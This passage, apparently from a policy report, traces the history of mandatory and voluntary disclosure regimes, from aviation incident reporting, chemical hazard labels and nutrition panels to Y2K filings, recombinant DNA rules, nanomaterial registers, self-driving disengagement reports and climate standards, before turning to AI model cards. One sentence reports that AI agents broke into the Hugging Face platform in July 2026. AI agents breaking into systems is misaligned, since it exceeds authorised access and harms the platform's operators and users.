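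The number of crashes the system has prevented is just as hard to measure. AOPA credits the system with helping show that controllers should state an altitude when they clear a flight for an approach. But the NTSB noted in November 1975, five months before NASA received its first report, that the FAA had already changed its procedures to provide for altitude restrictions.

### Whether safe harbors shield the negligent

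A safe harbor is a promise that a report made in good faith will not be used to punish the person who made it. ASRS has one, and the FAA adds a second protection. If it learns of a violation from another source, such as radar, it waives the fine or suspension under four conditions, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
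- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacked the competence or qualifications for the job.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still put the violation on record. If radar shows that our pilot descended too low, the FAA can open a case, and the pilot can use the stamped strip to avoid a suspension. A pilot who had broken another rule three years earlier could have their licence suspended, but the FAA could not use the report to prove its case.

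The original waiver was much more generous. Under the 1976 rules, one timely report protected everyone involved in an incident, including people who had reported nothing. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, attacked this "blanket immunity" for obstructing enforcement and proposed to abolish it. The president of the pilots' association AOPA told Congress that removing it would be "a return to ignorance." They compromised on a narrower waiver, which took effect that July. Reynard thought keeping the broad version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting program.

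Bond's objection to the 1976 rules was a good one, but it is much weaker against the present rules, which exclude repeat offenders and deliberate violations. A careless violation does not automatically count as inadvertent, either. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction*, a law firm's note, describes a case in which the NTSB upheld a penalty although the pilot had not broken the rule on purpose.

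Some careless pilots still benefit, since one whose mistake nobody else noticed can report it to NASA and keep flying without the FAA ever learning their name. But if the report could lead to punishment, many such pilots would say nothing, and the FAA wouldn't learn about the hazard either. Most people also don't seem to report only for protection, since AOPA says that about 42% of reports involve no violation. Reporting has also grown greatly since 1979, though heavier air traffic and online forms must account for some of that. Reynard concluded that a reporting system could start without a penalty waiver but would need a ban on using reports against the people who file them.

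### Which parts came from the crash

The crash gave officials a reason to build a national system, but much of the design was older or came later.

| Feature | Origin |
|---|---|
| Keeping accident reports out of lawsuits | Congress's 1934 amendment |
| Reporting without punishment | The FAA's near-collision program of 1968–1971 and United's program of January 1974 |
| One national channel for all kinds of hazard | The FAA's 1975 program, after the crash |
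| A neutral recipient | The agreement with NASA in August 1975, after pilots' groups rejected the FAA |
| A formal regulation against using reports for enforcement | The 1979 revision |
| A waiver limited to people who report and have a clean record | The 1979 revision |

People had raised the need for a national incident system in 1958, at the hearings on creating the FAA. The agency opened a channel for reporting every kind of hazard seventeen years later, within about five months of the crash. The October near miss had not prompted it to do so, because the public did not hear of it at the time.

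Like many disclosure laws that follow a crisis, the hurried first version needed fixing. Pilots had unusual power to get it fixed because the system was voluntary and depended on their reports. They wanted confidentiality, and granting it produced more information for everyone else. Companies that must disclose by law, by contrast, have usually used their influence to get weaker rules.

Other countries have since copied the design. NASA lists confidential reporting systems that began in Britain in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997. ICAO addresses voluntary incident reporting in Annex 19, its newer standard on safety management. In the United States, NASA runs a similar system for railways in partnership with the railway regulator. Some researchers now propose the same model for AI incidents.

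## Standards driven by conflicting state rules instead of disasters

Pilots could bargain over aviation reporting because the system depended on their cooperation. Factory workers and grocery shoppers had no such leverage over the companies whose information they wanted, but they could turn to state legislatures. When states pass different disclosure rules, companies that sell nationwide may ask for federal regulation they would otherwise oppose. This pressure helped produce American rules on workplace chemicals and nutrition labels, though no disaster prompted either. A rule on toxic pollution grew out of the same movement as the workplace chemical rule but passed after a disaster, so comparing these two rules gives some idea of what a crisis adds.

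### Why a company might ask for regulation

Suppose a paint maker sells in every state, and each state labelling law costs it $200,000 a year in separate labels, records and legal advice. A single national rule would cost it $600,000 a year. If only two states have laws, the company pays $400,000 and will fight the national rule. If five do, it pays $1 million, and the national rule would save it $400,000.

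The paint maker saves money only if the national law preempts, or overrides, state laws on the same subject. Otherwise it would pay for the national rule as well as the five state laws, or $1.6 million in all. Companies therefore tend to support a national law only if it includes preemption. They may also switch from opposing a national law to supporting one before the fifth state acts, if they expect more state laws.

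Supporters of disclosure have to decide whether gaining a rule in states that would never have passed one is worth the risk of losing stronger rules in the states that did.

### Workplace chemicals

In 1970 Congress told the Labor Department to require labels or other warnings about hazards at work. A federal survey published in 1972 estimated that 25 million workers, or one in four, might be exposed to at least one of nearly 8,000 hazards. Often neither the workers nor their employers knew which chemicals they were handling.

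The department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) moved slowly. OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1983) records that a federal research institute recommended a rule in 1974, and that an advisory committee proposed labels, data sheets and training in 1975. OSHA did not publish a full proposal until January 16, 1981, four days before President Carter left office. The Reagan administration withdrew it on February 12.

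Unions then took their campaign to the states. By late 1983 about twelve states and six local governments had rules on identifying hazardous substances, and about thirteen other states had considered bills. The rules covered different lists of chemicals and set different requirements for labels, data sheets and training. The National Paint and Coatings Association told OSHA that manufacturers could face "50 different chemical hazard warning systems" and asked for a federal rule that would override them.

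The main chemical and petroleum associations also supported a federal rule. Conflicting state laws were not the only reason supporters gave. Several companies argued that informed workers were safer, and aerospace manufacturers complained that they had struggled to get hazard information from their suppliers under voluntary arrangements. One of the few opponents, Master Chemical Corporation, said that customers already demanded this information and that a mandatory rule would take away the advantage it had earned by providing it. OSHA replied that many other companies did much less.

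States had passed fairly few right-to-know laws when industry asked for a federal rule. A 1989 law review note, *The Preemptive Effect of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act*, counts 53 such laws passed between 1980 and 1986. Only 14 date from 1983 or earlier. Another 14 followed in 1984, 22 in 1985 and 3 in 1986, so at least 39 came after the federal rule of November 1983. The prospect of more state laws probably mattered to companies as much as the laws already in force.

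The federal rule required chemical manufacturers to assess the hazards of their products from existing scientific evidence, label each container and write a material safety data sheet, which describes a chemical's dangers and how to handle it. Factories that bought the chemicals had to train their workers and give them access to the sheets. OSHA generally specified what information companies had to communicate but not its layout, so that companies with good programs could keep them. The threat of conflicting state rules had led to a federal mandate, but data sheets could still differ in format.

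### How the courts widened the rule

The 1983 rule protected only workers in manufacturing. According to *Eighteen Major Cases*, the Reagan administration had narrowed a Carter proposal that covered virtually all businesses. But in *United Steelworkers of America v. Auchter* (1985), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the Carter proposal was also limited to manufacturing and that the most significant change was a new exception for trade secrets.

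The steelworkers' union, the campaign group Public Citizen and several states had challenged the rule. OSHA defended limiting it to manufacturing by pointing out that the sector employed 32% of workers but accounted for more than half of reported illnesses from chemicals. The court accepted those figures but did not think they justified leaving out other workers. For example, a spray painter on a building site would not have to be given the training and data sheets that the rule required for a factory painter using the same paint. The judges told OSHA to cover other industries unless it could explain why that was not feasible.

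The court also narrowed the trade-secret exception. OSHA had let companies withhold a chemical's name even when a competitor could find it out by analysing the product, and had let only health professionals ask for names that companies kept secret. The judges rejected both provisions. But they ruled against the states on preemption, holding that the federal rule displaced state laws on informing manufacturing workers, although those laws were stricter in several respects.

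OSHA responded to the order on coverage by asking more questions, such as whether each industry had fixed work sites. In *United Steelworkers of America v. Pendergrass* (1987), the Third Circuit complained that OSHA already knew the answer for construction. The rule still did not cover about two-thirds of the workers under OSHA's protection, so the court gave the agency sixty days to extend it or justify each exclusion. OSHA published the wider rule that August. According to OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1994), further disputes kept it from taking full effect until January 1989, fifteen years after the first recommendation.

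No disaster forced OSHA to widen the rule, but the unions had unusually strong law on their side. The 1970 Act already required warnings for workers in general, so judges could hold the agency to it. If Congress had instead put the companies' preferred rule in a narrower Act, the unions would have had much less to enforce.

A common format took longer still. After complaints about the quality of data sheets, the Chemical Manufacturers Association formed a committee to write guidelines, which contributed to a voluntary industry standard in 1993 that OSHA later endorsed. In 2012, according to the trade magazine ISHN, OSHA aligned its rule with a United Nations system for classifying and labelling chemicals. That revision required sections to appear in a fixed order, 29 years after the original mandate.

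Even before the common format, the sheets seem to have been useful to employers. In a 1992 survey by Congress's audit office, 56% of employers reported a great or very great improvement in the information available, and 30% said they had switched to less hazardous chemicals because of it. The benefits to workers are less certain. Surveys suggest that workers understand only about 60% of the information on a data sheet. Every documented case of the information changing workers' behaviour comes from a unionized company, which suggests that unions helped workers use the disclosures the unions had campaigned for.

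### Nutrition labels

Food already had a partial standard for nutrition labels. Nutrition facts became widespread after the FDA moved to standardize them in 1973, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). But the FDA required them only for certain foods, such as those with added nutrients, so companies could leave them off many ordinary products.

In 1984 Kellogg began telling buyers of its All-Bran cereal that a high-fibre diet might reduce the risk of some cancers, a message it had developed with the National Cancer Institute. The FDA had traditionally treated a claim to prevent disease as a reason to regulate a food as a drug, but it did not stop Kellogg, and other companies followed with health claims of their own. State attorneys general began to challenge claims they considered misleading.

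Consumer groups, the American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association campaigned for mandatory nutrition labels as a public health measure. Food companies eventually joined them. Fung and colleagues say that the companies preferred a national law to a growing number of conflicting state requirements, and that some may have expected uniform labels to help them sell healthier products. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 barred states from requiring nutrition labels that differed from the federal one, although states could enforce the federal rules in court and still require safety warnings.

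The Act also standardized serving sizes. Without this, a common list of nutrients would have been of little use for comparing foods. Suppose one bag of crisps lists 5 grams of fat per 15-gram serving and another lists 9 grams per 30-gram serving. The first looks healthier, but it has 10 grams of fat per 30 grams. Federal rules based serving sizes on the amounts people usually eat, and from 1994 almost every packaged food carried the same panel.

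Nutrition labels had a required common format about four years after the mandate, compared with 29 years for chemical data sheets. One likely reason is that shoppers compare products, while workers usually look up one chemical at a time. Congress had also specified much of the label's content, which left companies less to arrange in their own way.

But the uniform panel did not cover all food. Congress exempted fast food, restaurant meals, fresh meat and seafood, and delicatessen items, and it handled dietary supplements separately. Together, these made up nearly half of consumer spending on food. Beef producers and supplement makers had lobbied hard. The label also changed slowly. Scientists had known since the 1970s that trans fats were especially harmful, according to *Eighteen Major Cases*, but companies did not have to list them until 2006.

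The labels' effect on what people bought is unclear. In industry surveys, about a third of shoppers in 1995 and 1996 said a label had recently led them to stop buying a product, roughly the same share as before the new rules. In 1997 the share fell to 28%. These surveys rely on shoppers' memories and cannot show whether companies made their recipes healthier.

Some of the numbers on the panel were also unreliable. Shen and colleagues cite FDA tests from 1994 in which 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A or C content. The FDA later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Shen and colleagues warn that rules on disclosing AI training data could have the same weakness. A common format makes figures look comparable, so shoppers may trust them even when hardly anyone checks them.

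### Bhopal and the Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing more than 2,000 people and injuring more than 100,000. In October 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, mainly to help American communities prepare for chemical accidents. Three influential senators also backed a small provision on routine pollution. It required manufacturers that used or produced large amounts of listed chemicals to report each year how much of each they released into the air, water or land. The Environmental Protection Agency published the reports as the Toxics Release Inventory.

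Labor and community groups had argued for a decade that people had a right to know about the chemicals around them. The Bhopal disaster gave them a chance to extend that right from workers to neighbours.

The Bhopal disaster's clearest effect was to speed up legislation. Congress acted less than two years later, while OSHA had taken nine years to turn its first recommendation into a narrow rule. This comparison slightly overstates the disaster's effect, since campaigners had already established the idea of a right to know by 1984. The number of new state right-to-know laws peaked in 1985, so the disaster may also have helped the state campaign.

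Bhopal did not lead to broad reporting requirements. The pollution rule at first covered only the same manufacturing industries as OSHA's rule, and companies blocked a requirement to report the chemicals they used as well as those they released. The rule's annual totals of routine emissions also would not have warned Bhopal's residents of a sudden leak, although other parts of the Act dealt with emergencies.

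| | Workplace chemicals | Nutrition labels | Toxics Release Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 1983 | 1990 | 1986 |
| Common format | Voluntary in 1993, compulsory from the 2012 revision | Compulsory in 1994 | Pounds of each chemical from the start, but with different estimation methods |
| Main gaps at first | Workers outside manufacturing | Restaurants, fresh meat, supplements | Power plants, mines, chemical use |
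| Effect on state laws | Overrode laws on informing manufacturing workers, unless OSHA approved a state plan | Overrode different nutrition labels | Left community right-to-know laws in place |

Congress left state laws on community disclosure in place in 1986. Bhopal may have weakened manufacturers' bargaining position enough that supporters of the federal law did not have to offer them preemption. But differing state rules were also less of a burden for factories, because a factory reports its pollution in the state where it operates, while a can of paint needs a label that is legal in every state where it is sold. We cannot tell from one case which explanation is right or whether both are.

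The reports had a larger effect than almost anyone expected, including the EPA, which had regarded them as burdensome paperwork. Journalists ranked the biggest polluters, and companies such as Monsanto and 3M promised dramatic cuts. According to EPA figures that Fung and colleagues cite, reported releases of listed chemicals fell from 3.2 billion pounds in 1988 to 1.5 billion in 1999. They give the reduction as 45.5%, but those two totals imply 53%. The UN called for guidance to help other countries build similar systems, and countries including Mexico, Canada, Indonesia and the Philippines responded.

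How far actual pollution fell is less certain. Companies could change their estimation methods, and few outsiders checked the figures. Congress also tightened air pollution law in 1990, so disclosure can't account for the whole decline.

Releases can also become more dangerous while falling in pounds. Suppose a factory stops releasing 10,000 pounds of a mild solvent and instead releases 500 pounds of a chemical 100 times as toxic per pound. Its reported releases fall by 95%, but their toxicity rises fivefold, because 500 pounds of the new chemical are as toxic as 50,000 pounds of the solvent. A measure that accounted for toxicity would have been more useful to neighbours, but regulators lacked reliable information about how toxic many chemicals were and how much of them people were exposed to.

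### When state rules lead to a national standard

Conflicting state rules do not always lead companies to support a national one. Companies seem most likely to support one when they sell the same product across state lines and the disclosure has to go with it. Restaurants, by contrast, serve their meals in one place, so a different hygiene grade card in the next state creates no extra work for them. Los Angeles began posting grades in 1998, and several other cities had similar systems, but by 2005 only Tennessee and North Carolina had them statewide. Most hospitals also operate within a single state, which may partly explain why differing state rules on medical errors did not persuade them to support a national public system.

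Mortgage lending fits the same pattern. Community groups had won reporting rules in states such as Illinois, California and Massachusetts before Congress acted in 1975, but the banking industry still opposed a national law. Most banks were local at the time because the law limited interstate banking. AI developers are more like paint makers because they offer the same models across the country and now face separate laws in California, New York and Illinois.

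The route also depends on supporters who can win in the states and keep fighting afterwards, as unions did. Their state campaigns gave chemical companies more reason to want a federal rule, and without their lawsuits that rule might have stayed limited to manufacturing for much longer. Organised supporters thus supplied some of the pressure that a crisis supplies elsewhere, although they needed many more years.

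The main danger of the bargain is a weak national rule. In 1983, manufacturing workers lost some protections in states with strict laws and gained new ones in states with no law. According to the law review note, six states still had no right-to-know law for either workers or communities in 1989. State laws could also go unenforced. A witness from a New York workers' safety group told OSHA that her state's law was admirable but nobody enforced it, and she asked for a strong federal standard to complement it.

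Congress can reduce the risk by making the national rule a minimum and letting states go further, but companies then have less reason to support it. OSHA compromised by letting a state keep a separate rule if the rule was at least as effective as the federal one and met a compelling need. The state also had to take on the cost of enforcement, and the Third Circuit doubted that the states suing OSHA would apply on those terms.

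Preemption can also remove the pressure that produced the national standard. Once states cannot add their own requirements, companies no longer need better federal rules to avoid conflicting state ones. That may help explain why nutrition labels became uniform so quickly but did not include trans fats until 2006.

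## Attempts to standardize disclosure before any harm

The workplace chemical rule and nutrition labels both dealt with harm that was already happening, though neither followed a disaster. Chemicals were making workers ill, and poor diets were contributing to heart disease. Setting a common disclosure format before any harm occurs is harder because supporters cannot point to victims and nobody knows for certain which facts will matter. Annex 13 came close to this, but it followed decades of air crashes.

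Five other attempts offer a better test, and the same four questions apply to each:

- Did disclosers use a common format, with the same items defined in the same way?
- Did most of the organisations concerned comply?
- Did anyone else use the information to make decisions?
- Did the regime last as long as the risk?

By this test, attempts to standardize disclosure before any harm have succeeded at least twice, with the forms that American stockbrokers filed before the year 2000 and with the rules for early genetic engineering. Both sets of requirements were narrow, and in both cases the body that received the reports could stop the work.

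### The Year 2000 problem

Many computer programs stored years as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. In January 2000, for example, a brokerage's system might fail to process payment for a trade made the previous month. Companies knew years ahead when the trouble would peak. By mid-1998, 44% of the companies in one trade association's survey had already had disruptions, but there had been no public disaster.

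The SEC told listed companies that existing rules already required them to discuss the Year 2000 computer problem if it could seriously affect their business, but few did at first. According to the SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998), only 10% of annual reports filed in early 1997 contained the phrase "Year 2000". The phrase appeared in 25% of quarterly reports after SEC staff published guidance that October, and in 70% of annual reports after they made the guidance more specific in January 1998.

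Many companies still disclosed very little of substance. In August 1998 the SEC told them to cover their readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans. Congress was also pressing the SEC, and Senator Robert Bennett had introduced a bill to force better disclosure. SEC (1999) compared what 349 companies reported before and after the new guidance.

| Item | Reports for the end of 1997 | Reports for September 1998 |
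|---|---|---|
| Expected completion dates | 6% | 74% |
| Risks from suppliers and other outside parties | 32% | 87% |
| Worst-case scenario | 0% | 68% |
| Contingency plans | 0% | 59% |
| Money already spent on repairs | 7% | 41% |

The guidance was not the only reason disclosure improved, because the problem was also getting closer. The sample also makes companies' disclosure look better than it was, since it left out companies that had not mentioned the problem at all. The SEC wrote to 973 of those companies to ask why they hadn't.

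Even the fuller reports were hard to compare. The SEC acknowledged that the phases of a repair program had no universal definitions, and it let companies measure progress by money spent or by work remaining. A company that had spent 80% of its repair budget but still had half the work to do could honestly have described itself as 80% or 50% finished. Mutual funds' statements were alike but told investors little. Nearly 98% of 11,290 fund filings mentioned the year 2000, usually in general terms.

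Brokers had to do more. The SEC made them file a special form, the first part of which SEC (1998) describes as a "check-the-box" questionnaire. Larger firms also had to write an account of their preparations. The first forms were due on August 31, 1998. Seven weeks later the SEC charged 37 firms with failing to file all or part of the form, and the brokers' own regulatory body pursued another 59 for filing late. SEC (1998) lists penalties of $5,000 to $25,000 for the firms that settled. Nearly all the brokers required to file seem to have complied, since about 8,300 were registered at the time and only the smallest were exempt.

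The SEC's staff used the forms to find firms that were falling behind, and investors could read them too. The SEC also proposed to shut down any broker that was not ready in time. By its target date of August 31, 1999, 23 brokers and one transfer agent (a firm that records who owns shares) had admitted that essential systems were not ready. All 24 certified that they had fixed those systems by mid-November, according to the SEC's *Disclosure Documents Indicate All Broker Dealers and Non-Bank Transfer Agents Ready* (1999).

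Congress tried to encourage disclosure without requiring it. Companies feared that if they admitted to a faulty system, customers would use the admission against them in court. The U.S. Congress' *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) gave them a safe harbor:

- Private plaintiffs generally could not use a labelled "readiness disclosure" as evidence that what it said was true.
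- A person suing over a false statement generally had to prove that the company knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless.
- Companies could share information about repairs without breaking antitrust law.
- The protection for statements covered those made up to July 14, 2001. It did not extend to SEC filings in lawsuits under the securities laws.

The Act did not require disclosure or set a common format that would have made statements comparable. Four months after it passed, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found that disclosure was still poor in most industries and compared self-reporting to letting students grade their own tests. A year later, the committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), observed that nearly every business with a website had linked to a statement about its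 readiness. The Act may have increased the number of these statements.

Companies and countries also stopped being candid once the deadline passed. The committee noted that they had no incentive to report failures after January 1, 2000. On an official international website, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many there.

The harm that the disclosures prevented is harder to estimate. Americans spent about $100 billion on the problem and had only minor failures, but countries that prepared much less also did better than expected. The committee argued that latecomers had learned from information that others shared, which is plausible, but the committee was partly judging its own work.

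### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. Although nobody was known to have fallen ill from the research, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their conclusions into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

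The guidelines were mainly rules for containing experiments, but they also required disclosure. They defined four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks, and graded bacteria by how poorly they would survive outside the lab. Scientists had to use these terms, which were the same across universities, to describe each proposed experiment to their university's biosafety committee. The university then had to certify to NIH that the precautions were adequate, and scientists had to report serious accidents.

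NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for much of American biomedical research and could withdraw the money. Nearly all laboratories with NIH grants therefore participated, though some researchers broke the rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the copies and started again, but the public learned of the breach only from a report in the journal *Science*.

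The guidelines did not bind private companies. Congress considered several bills in 1977 that would have extended them to industry, but passed none. Many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for everyone in the city.

As experiments continued without accidents, NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1978 and eventually exempted most routine work. This resembles the regular reassessment that Romano recommends for financial laws, and it probably helps explain why scientists never revolted against the rules. Critics complained that the people who wanted to do the experiments had written the rules. But biosafety committees were still reviewing experiments under the guidelines half a century later, so the regime passes all four parts of the test.

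### Nanomaterials

Nanomaterials contain particles about 1 to 100 nanometres across, and a substance can behave differently at that size. By the mid-2000s companies were using nanomaterials in sunscreens, paints and tyres, but regulators knew little about the risks. Britain ran a voluntary reporting scheme for companies from 2006 to 2008 and received about a dozen submissions.

The EPA tried a similar approach in January 2008. It asked companies in its basic program for what they already knew about their materials, and those in a more demanding program to help with new tests. The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008) included a common form but made it optional. The agency approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the program at over 30 meetings.

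By December 2008, 29 companies and associations had sent information on 123 materials, and four companies had joined the testing program. In its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), the EPA judged that the program "can be considered successful", but admitted that many of the gaps in safety data remained. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, criticized the program in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), pointing out that, by the EPA's own estimate, the submissions covered less than 10% of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials probably in commercial production. The EPA did not make reporting compulsory until 2017, and then required each company to report on a material only once.

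Since January 2013, France has required anyone who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year to declare it online. In the first six months, more than 930 companies and other organisations filed 3,409 declarations covering 500,000 tonnes, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *1er recensement des nanoparticules*. The French and American totals aren't directly comparable, because France includes distributors and several firms may declare the same material as it moves down the supply chain. But the gap is too wide for this to explain all of it.

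The French register has lasted, and its managers published another annual report in January 2026. But many of the data are poor. ANSES, the French health and safety agency that runs the register, reviewed it after eight years and concluded in *Nanomaterials* that missing and low-quality data made it hard to trace the materials or use the declarations to protect public health. In *Dispositif national EpiNano* (2025), Santé publique France, the national public health agency, put the materials declared each year at 300,000 to 400,000 tonnes but could not say how many workers might be exposed to them.

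The definition of a nanomaterial isn't settled either. France counts a substance as one if someone deliberately made it at the nanoscale and a minimum share of its particles are small enough. In 2022 the European Commission recommended a different definition, which would add some substances to the register and remove others. The French register passes the tests of participation and duration, but hardly the test of use.

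### Disengagement reports

California began regulating tests of self-driving cars in September 2014, three and a half years before a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Companies needed a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test on public roads, and they had to file a yearly report of every "disengagement". A disengagement was any time the technology failed and the car left autonomous mode, or the test driver had to take over for safety.

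The second half of that definition left companies much discretion. Google acknowledged that its drivers took over many thousands of times a year, for many reasons. It used computer simulations to work out what would have happened if the driver had done nothing, and generally left out cases in which the car would have been fine. Its first report listed 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles, or one every 1,244 miles. Tesla reported none, while Bosch, a car parts company, listed 625 in 935 miles, or one every mile and a half, though it had planned them as part of its tests.

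The DMV later issued a standard form, but companies still had to judge for themselves which takeovers were necessary. Journalists nevertheless ranked them every year by this formula:

Miles per disengagement = miles driven in autonomous mode ÷ number of disengagements

In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu ranked first with about 18,000 miles per disengagement, ahead of Waymo, formerly Google's project, with about 13,200. But Baidu had driven only 108,300 miles and reported six disengagements, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles and reported 110. Four more disengagements would have put Baidu behind Waymo. A company could also improve its score by testing on quiet roads or, more dangerously, by discouraging drivers from taking over. Waymo and Cruise both publicly rejected the ranking.

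Most companies with permits filed their reports because the DMV could take their permits away, but some companies avoided the requirement. In December 2016, Uber started testing in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that its cars needed too much supervision to count as autonomous. The DMV cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which did not require such reports. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Tesla has used a similar argument to avoid reporting most of its driving.

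The reports also covered less of the industry's driving as it matured, because they applied to tests and not to commercial service. It took the DMV until April 2025, more than ten years after the original rule, to propose replacing them with reports on system failures, stranded cars and sudden braking. These events are easier to define, and some, such as a robotaxi blocking a junction, also matter more to other people on the road.

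### Climate reporting

Climate change was already doing harm when regulators began to standardize climate disclosure, but they hoped to prevent a financial harm. Investors who had misjudged how floods or new carbon taxes would affect companies might suddenly realize their mistake and all sell at once. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, set up a task force to decide what companies should report.

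In 2017 the task force recommended 11 disclosures on governance, strategy, risk management, and measurements and targets. It could use an existing unit, because companies already had a common method for converting different greenhouse gases into tonnes of carbon dioxide. In its last review, in 2023, the task force found that 58% of more than 1,300 large companies made at least five of the 11 disclosures, up from 18% two years earlier. Only 4% made all 11.

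In June 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board turned the recommendations into a formal standard. The board belongs to the same foundation that oversees international accounting rules, but it cannot require anyone to use the standard. By mid-2025, 36 jurisdictions had adopted it or were moving towards doing so.

Meanwhile, the United States and Europe were backing away from mandatory disclosure. The SEC adopted a weaker climate rule of its own in March 2024, put it on hold a month later when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court in March 2025. The European Union, which also wrote its AI Act without waiting for an AI disaster, had planned to require about 50,000 companies to report on sustainability in a common format. In 2025 it delayed the deadlines for most of them. In February 2026 it limited the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more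 than €450 million in sales, exempting well over 80% of the companies it had planned to cover.

Coffee's account of financial reform fits this retreat well. Companies complained about the cost, and no sudden climate-related crash had given scattered investors a reason to defend the rules. But the standard hasn't collapsed, since other countries are still adopting it and many large companies operate in several of them. Banks and investors use the figures, for example to estimate possible losses on loans to heavy polluters. Climate reporting has a common format, but few companies comply fully, and it is too early to say whether the practice will last.

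### What the successes shared

| Regime | Common format | Participation | Use by others | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000, listed companies | Common topics only | 70% of annual reports by early 1998 | Unclear | Until the date passed |
| Year 2000, brokers | Yes | Nearly all | Yes | Until the date passed |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Nearly all NIH-funded laboratories | Yes | Since 1976 |
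| Nanomaterials, US program of 2008 | Optional form | 29 companies and associations | Little | Two years |
| Nanomaterials, France | Yes, with a disputed definition | Over 930 declarants in the first six months | Limited | Since 2013 |
| Self-driving tests, California | Common form, inconsistent counting | Most permit holders | Misleading rankings | Over ten years, with a replacement proposed |
| Climate | Yes, from 2023 | 58% in part, 4% in full | Yes | Weakened from 2025 |

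The table is more useful for comparing the regimes with each other than for estimating a success rate. Two of the seven attempts succeeded, but all seven are well known, and many others probably never got past the proposal stage.

The SEC could fine or close a broker, and NIH could stop a laboratory's grants. The EPA's program had no such leverage and attracted few companies. France and California also had leverage, but they got many reports of doubtful value, since it is easier to make a company file a report than to ensure the report is good.

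Each report from a broker or biologist also went to someone whose job was to act on it. SEC staff looked for firms to examine, and a biosafety committee had to decide whether an experiment could go ahead. An incomplete answer could therefore cause trouble for the person who gave it. Nobody had to decide whether to approve a French company's nanomaterial based on its declaration, or a self-driving car based on its disengagements.

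An agreed unit of reporting also mattered. A computer system either handled dates in 2000 or did not, and experts could check whether a laboratory met the P3 requirements. But whether an event counted as a disengagement depended on a company's opinion of what would otherwise have happened. NIH's containment levels were partly guesswork in 1976, but NIH could revise them within two years as scientists learned more.

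Knowing who the disclosers are seems to matter more than having few of them. There were thousands of brokers, but the SEC had a list of them and could quickly see who had not filed. The EPA had to search for companies that made nanomaterials. A fixed deadline that no one could postpone helped in the Year 2000 case, but the DNA guidelines lasted for decades without one. Such a deadline may also be the hardest feature for reformers to copy, since most risks have no date attached and politicians can postpone deadlines they set themselves, as happened with Europe's climate rules.

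### Whether the fear came from earlier disasters

Sceptics can object that none of these regimes truly anticipated harm, because the fears behind each came from an earlier disaster. The DNA case supports this objection, since millions of Americans had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, the virus in Berg's planned experiment, before manufacturers removed the virus in the early 1960s. Climate reporting owes something to the 2008 financial crisis, since governments created the Financial Stability Board in response. Nanomaterials reminded people of asbestos, another useful material with tiny fibres, and in 2008 researchers found that some long carbon nanotubes caused similar damage in mice.

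The objection fits the Year 2000 case less well. The fear behind the brokers' forms came mostly from forecasts, and no famous computer disaster had prompted them. But the SEC could demand the forms only because Congress had created it after the crash of 1929. That earlier crisis left behind an institution with legal powers, which can last decades longer than public fear.

But if any earlier disaster in any field counts, no example can disprove the objection, because every attempt came after some disaster. The objection also can't explain why some attempts did better than others. Americans and the French both knew what asbestos had done, but the EPA made reporting optional and heard from 29 companies and associations, while France required it by law and heard from more than 930.

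## AI documentation and reporting rules written before the 2026 incidents

AI developers were documenting their models years before any law required it, and several governments made parts of that documentation compulsory without waiting for a disaster. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois had all settled their main rules by the end of May 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. These rules required developers to publish and report information but set few common formats, which left AI disclosure at the start of that summer roughly where company accounts were in 1934.

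### From model cards to system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed that every machine-learning model come with a short "model card". The card would explain what the model was for, what data its developers had used to train and test it, and how well it worked for different groups of people. For a program that detects smiles in photographs, for example, they reported separate error rates for older and younger men and women, because a good average can hide poor results for one group.

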